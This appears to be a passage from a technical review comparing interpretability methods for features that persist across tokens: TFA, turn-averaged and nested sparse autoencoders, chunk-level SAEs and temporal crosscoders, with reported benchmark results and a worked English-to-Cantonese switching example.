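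With all entries kept, the two groups' results still conflict. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA matched BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, while Luo and colleagues found it about 11 percentage points worse. Luo and colleagues trained every method on the same number of tokens, which may not be enough for a much larger network like TFA. TFA can also be hard to train. Lubana and colleagues report that its two parts compete to explain the activations, and in some runs the novel part suddenly dominated and left the predicted part useless. They did little tuning and present TFA as an example of an approach, not a finished tool.

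TFA has about 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 25 million for a standard SAE on Pythia-160M and 76 million on Gemma 2 2B. Its attention layer has 1.07 billion of them, equivalent to four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. The layer's parameter count therefore grows with the square of the dictionary size. With 65,536 latents, it would need about 17 billion parameters.

Lubana and colleagues found that the predicted codes vary in relatively few directions, even though each code has many active entries. Limiting the number of dimensions inside the attention layer would make TFA much smaller, and when they tried this, reconstruction stayed about as good. These results suggest that the predicted part is simple in a way that counting active entries misses, but they don't show that any one direction stands for a single property such as "French".

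Both groups used automated descriptions only for the novel code. In tests by Luo and colleagues, these descriptions predicted activity less accurately than descriptions of BatchTopK latents did (0.74 versus 0.91 on Pythia-160M). So TFA moves lasting properties from the part that researchers can label to a part they have studied mainly through similarities and plots.

### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start from the problem that a per-token SAE gives researchers studying a conversation a separate list of latents for every token. In the chat data used in the full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, an assistant turn averages about 168 tokens. With 128 active latents per token, an average turn has over 21,000 activations to read.

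A turn-averaged SAE replaces these with about 128. It takes the average of the model's vectors over the turn,

x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ

and learns to rebuild x̄ in the usual way. The average has the same number of dimensions as a single vector, so the architecture and the training code stay the same.

Averaging keeps slow signals and removes fast ones. In the cosine transform described earlier, the average is wave 0, the flat one. Every other wave has highs and lows that cancel over the full turn. A feature that is active at strength s on a share d of the tokens adds ds to the average. In a 200-token turn, three features that all reach a strength of 10 contribute very different amounts:

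| Feature | Active tokens | Strength in the average |
|---|---|---|
| French | 190 | 9.5 |
| Comma | 8 | 0.4 |
| One surname | 1 | 0.05 |

Training a per-token SAE rewards it equally for representing each of the three wherever it is active. A turn-averaged SAE with limited capacity will usually represent French but not the surname.

The average measures a feature's total activity, though, not how long it stays active without a break. A block of 100 French tokens gives the same average as 100 French tokens scattered through English text. Like LDA, a turn-averaged SAE ignores word order, although the model's vectors already reflect it. The average also can't distinguish a feature active at strength 10 on half the tokens from one active at strength 5 on all of them.

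### Keeping the tokens as well

A turn-averaged SAE can't reconstruct individual tokens, so Der and colleagues tried two ways of combining it with a per-token SAE.

The decoupled version writes each vector as x̄ + (xₜ − x̄) and trains one SAE on each part, each with half the usual budget of 128 active latents. This version is awkward for studying causes because removing a turn-level latent from the model's vectors changes every token in the turn by the same amount. The difference between each token's vector and the average stays the same, so the per-token SAE's input doesn't change.

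The nested version is a single SAE with two groups of latents, like a Matryoshka SAE. The full dictionary must rebuild each token, and the inner group must also rebuild the turn's average when it receives that average as input:

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the full reconstruction of token t, x̂_inner is the inner group's reconstruction of the average, and α sets the weight of the second task.

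The table gives each version's squared error as a share of the activations' squared length. A reconstruction of all zeros would score 1.

| | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, equal groups | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

Each simple SAE does badly on the other's task, because an average over many tokens differs from any single token. The nested version does each task almost as well as the simple SAE trained for it. The decoupled version does worse, probably because neither of its SAEs can use the other's share of the budget.

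### Better descriptions, worse identification

Der and colleagues compared the latents' usefulness on 2,000 assistant turns. Claude wrote a short description of each latent and summarized each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent. To get one list of latents per turn from the per-token and nested SAEs, the researchers ranked latents by either their strongest or their total activation in the turn.

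Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written the summaries, then acted as judge in two tasks. In the first, it received a list of latent descriptions and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. In the second, it received the summary and two lists, and chose the list that described the turn more completely.

| Latents | Correct turn out of ten | Average preference rate for completeness |
|---|---|---|
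| Per-token, strongest | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, total | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, total | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, strongest | 57.3% | 3.4% |

In direct comparisons with the strongest per-token latents, the judge preferred the turn-averaged ones 79.7% of the time. The summary in *Circuits Updates* by Der and colleagues gives 77%. The preference ranged from 51% to 84% across four judge setups, and the setup with the lowest figure produced near-random answers.

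The split makes sense because a rare name or phrase is the easiest way to tell one turn from nine others, and averaging removes such details. But the completeness test probably favours general descriptions, because the researchers told Claude not to quote or paraphrase the turn in its summary. A latent for a particular phrase can describe the turn accurately and still match none of the 24 fields.

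The nested SAE's poor results are harder to explain, because its reconstruction was good and about 99% of its top latents came from the inner group, which should represent the whole turn. So low reconstruction error did not guarantee useful descriptions.

In one of the paper's examples, the assistant answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged latent had the description "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Such errors would be useful to detect, but the turns that activate this latent most include other wrong answers to almost the same puzzle. The latent might respond to the type of puzzle, which the assistant often gets wrong. Testing it on the correct answer, 88, would help show whether it responds to the error or to the puzzle.

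### Long documents and smaller graphs

A turn-averaged SAE can encode a document of any length, because the average of 30,000 vectors has the same number of dimensions as the average of 100. Der and colleagues tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of a typical training turn. For a research paper on drawing realistic grass, the turn-averaged latents included ones for computer graphics, programming and academic writing. The list of per-token latents, ranked by total activation, had none for computer graphics. The researchers chose the two documents they present from about 50, so this example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

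Short passages also have little effect on such a long average. A 200-token French passage with a strength of 10 would add less than 0.07 to the average of a 30,000-token document. So a persistent feature has to last for a large share of the span, not just for many tokens.

Averaging also simplifies attribution graphs, which researchers use to trace how a model produced an output. Each node is an active latent, and each edge estimates how much one latent affects another in a later layer. With per-token latents, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 128,000 possible nodes across four layers. Averaging latents over each turn reduces that to about 5,000.

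To check the graphs, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence on the answer rose each time, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token and nested latents, also grouped by turn, gave nearly the same increases, so turn-averaging made no clear difference to accuracy in this test.

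The turn-averaged SAE did worse in other tests. When the researchers changed latents directly, the effects matched the graph's estimates less closely for turn-averaged latents than for the others. Turn-averaged graphs left more of the model's computation unexplained, and nested graphs left the least. The nested SAE therefore looks like the better choice for tracing causes, despite its poor descriptions.

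### Predicting the next passage

A turn-averaged SAE has to rebuild whatever is in the average, including a word that is common only in that turn. *Beyond Token Scale* tests a way to favour properties that carry over from one passage to the next. The researchers split documents into neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE, Mean-Chunk, rebuilds a chunk's own average, and another, Cross-Chunk, uses that average to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk. A surname that occurs only in the first chunk doesn't help with that prediction the way "French" does.

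The language model processes the two chunks separately and restarts token numbering for each, so information can't leak from one chunk to the other through attention, and a slowly changing position signal can't distinguish early chunks from late ones. The Temporal SAE's training doesn't include either safeguard.

The researchers compared these SAEs with per-token ones on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. In a random sample of latents, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk represented a general concept, compared with 17.2% of those from BatchTopK. When the task was to match passages from the same document that shared few words, the correct passage was among Cross-Chunk's top five matches 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE.

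Cross-Chunk also scored highest on persistence. The score is the probability that a latent is active in two neighbouring chunks, minus the same probability for chunks from different documents. This is close to what Cross-Chunk learns to do, so its lead is not surprising. Common latents also tend to score higher than rare ones. If a latent is active throughout a share q of documents and nowhere else, its score is q − q². That is 25 percentage points for a property of half of all documents, but only about 1 point for French if 1% of documents are in French. Dividing by q would make the comparison fairer to rare features.

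### One latent for a window of tokens

Crosscoders began as a way to follow features through a model's layers. Anthropic (2024) introduced them as a variant of the SAE that reads from and writes to several layers at once. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that each layer has its own encoder, but all the encoders feed one shared set of latents, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild every layer.

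*Crosscoding Through Time* applies this idea to positions in a text. For a window of w tokens, a crosscoder of this kind has the form

u = S(Σᵢ Eᵢxₜ₊ᵢ + b)

x̂ₜ₊ᵢ = Dᵢu

where i runs from 0 to w − 1, Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the encoder and decoder for position i, b is a bias, and S keeps only a few latents active. The code u describes the whole window.

Each latent has one strength per window but a separate direction at every position. A latent for French could have nearly the same direction throughout the window, while a latent for "prime factors" could have one direction for "prime" and another for "factors". The same dictionary can therefore represent both lasting properties and short sequences without anyone deciding in advance which latents should be slow.

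Using windows also reduces the number of activations. With 16-token windows that don't overlap, the French latent activates 20 times in a 320-token French passage instead of 320 times. But the crosscoder still has to detect French separately in each window. Each extra position in a window also needs its own encoder and decoder, so a window of hundreds of tokens would need hundreds of each.

*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks for comparing such methods. Temporal crosscoders beat both conventional and temporal alternatives in both synthetic settings and two of the four real ones, but had no advantage over the best alternative in the other two. No other design led in as many settings.

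The most striking result was for backtracking, when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Temporal crosscoders detected it at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at making the model do it. Backtracking may take several words to recognise, which is a good reason to encode them together. But because it is an event rather than a property that lasts for a whole document, success at this task is not evidence that the latents stay active for hundreds of tokens.

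Models often signal backtracking with words such as "wait", so a method can also appear to detect backtracking when it is only detecting those words. When *Beyond Token Scale* removed such cues, Mean-Chunk still found 66% of the cases, while BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE found under 5%. The same check would show how much of the crosscoders' advantage depends on cue words.

### A text that switches to Cantonese

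Suppose one turn has 200 tokens of English followed by 100 of Cantonese, and the model represents the current language at a strength of 10 at every token. No published experiment appears to have compared the methods on such a text, so the results below are rough predictions from their designs.

| | Token 150 (English) | Token 201 (first Cantonese token) | Token 250 (Cantonese) |
|---|---|---|---|
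| TFA, predicted code | English | English | Cantonese |
| TFA, novel code | Details of the current word | Cantonese | Details of the current word |
| Turn-averaged SAE | English 6.7, Cantonese 3.3 | The same | The same |
| Temporal crosscoder, 16-token windows | English | English and Cantonese, each at about half strength | Cantonese |

At token 201, TFA can predict only from English text. Unless something like "she replied in Cantonese" came just before, the novel code has to represent the new language and correct for the English that TFA wrongly predicted. From token 202, the attention layer can give most of its weight to the earlier Cantonese tokens, so the predicted code can change within a few tokens, much faster than a Persistent SAE latent with a long memory. "Cantonese" then disappears from the novel code, although the text is still in Cantonese.

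The turn-averaged SAE produces one code for the whole turn. That code can show that both languages are present and roughly in what proportion, but not which came first. If the user wrote in English and the assistant replied in Cantonese, the two turns would have separate codes, so the switch would be obvious. The nested version can also encode each token, so it could locate a switch within a turn.

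The decoupled version separates persistent features cleanly only if they last for the whole turn. When only part of a turn is in Cantonese, subtracting the average leaves the Cantonese feature at −3.3 on the English tokens and +6.7 on the Cantonese ones. The SAE meant for token-level detail then has to represent a property that lasts for 100 tokens.

For the temporal crosscoder, the difficult window covers tokens 193 to 208, with eight tokens in each language. A latent has only one strength in that window. If the English latent has the same direction at every position, its best fit is half strength throughout, which leaves half of the English signal's squared strength unexplained. A latent for "English, then Cantonese" would fit better, but the dictionary would need one for each pair of languages and each place the switch could fall. Overlapping windows would help locate the switch.

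Real Cantonese makes the timing less clear because it shares many characters with standard written Chinese. The first token may show only that the text is Chinese, and a typically Cantonese character such as 唔 ("not") may identify it as Cantonese a few tokens later. A turn-averaged SAE, or a crosscoder whose window includes that character, can then label the earlier tokens as Cantonese too. This is useful for labelling the text, but it can misrepresent what the model had computed at token 201. TFA doesn't have this problem because it uses only the current and earlier tokens.

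If the text returned to English at token 301, TFA's attention layer could immediately draw on the first 200 tokens. English would hardly count as new, so someone watching only the novel code would see the switch to Cantonese but might miss the switch back.
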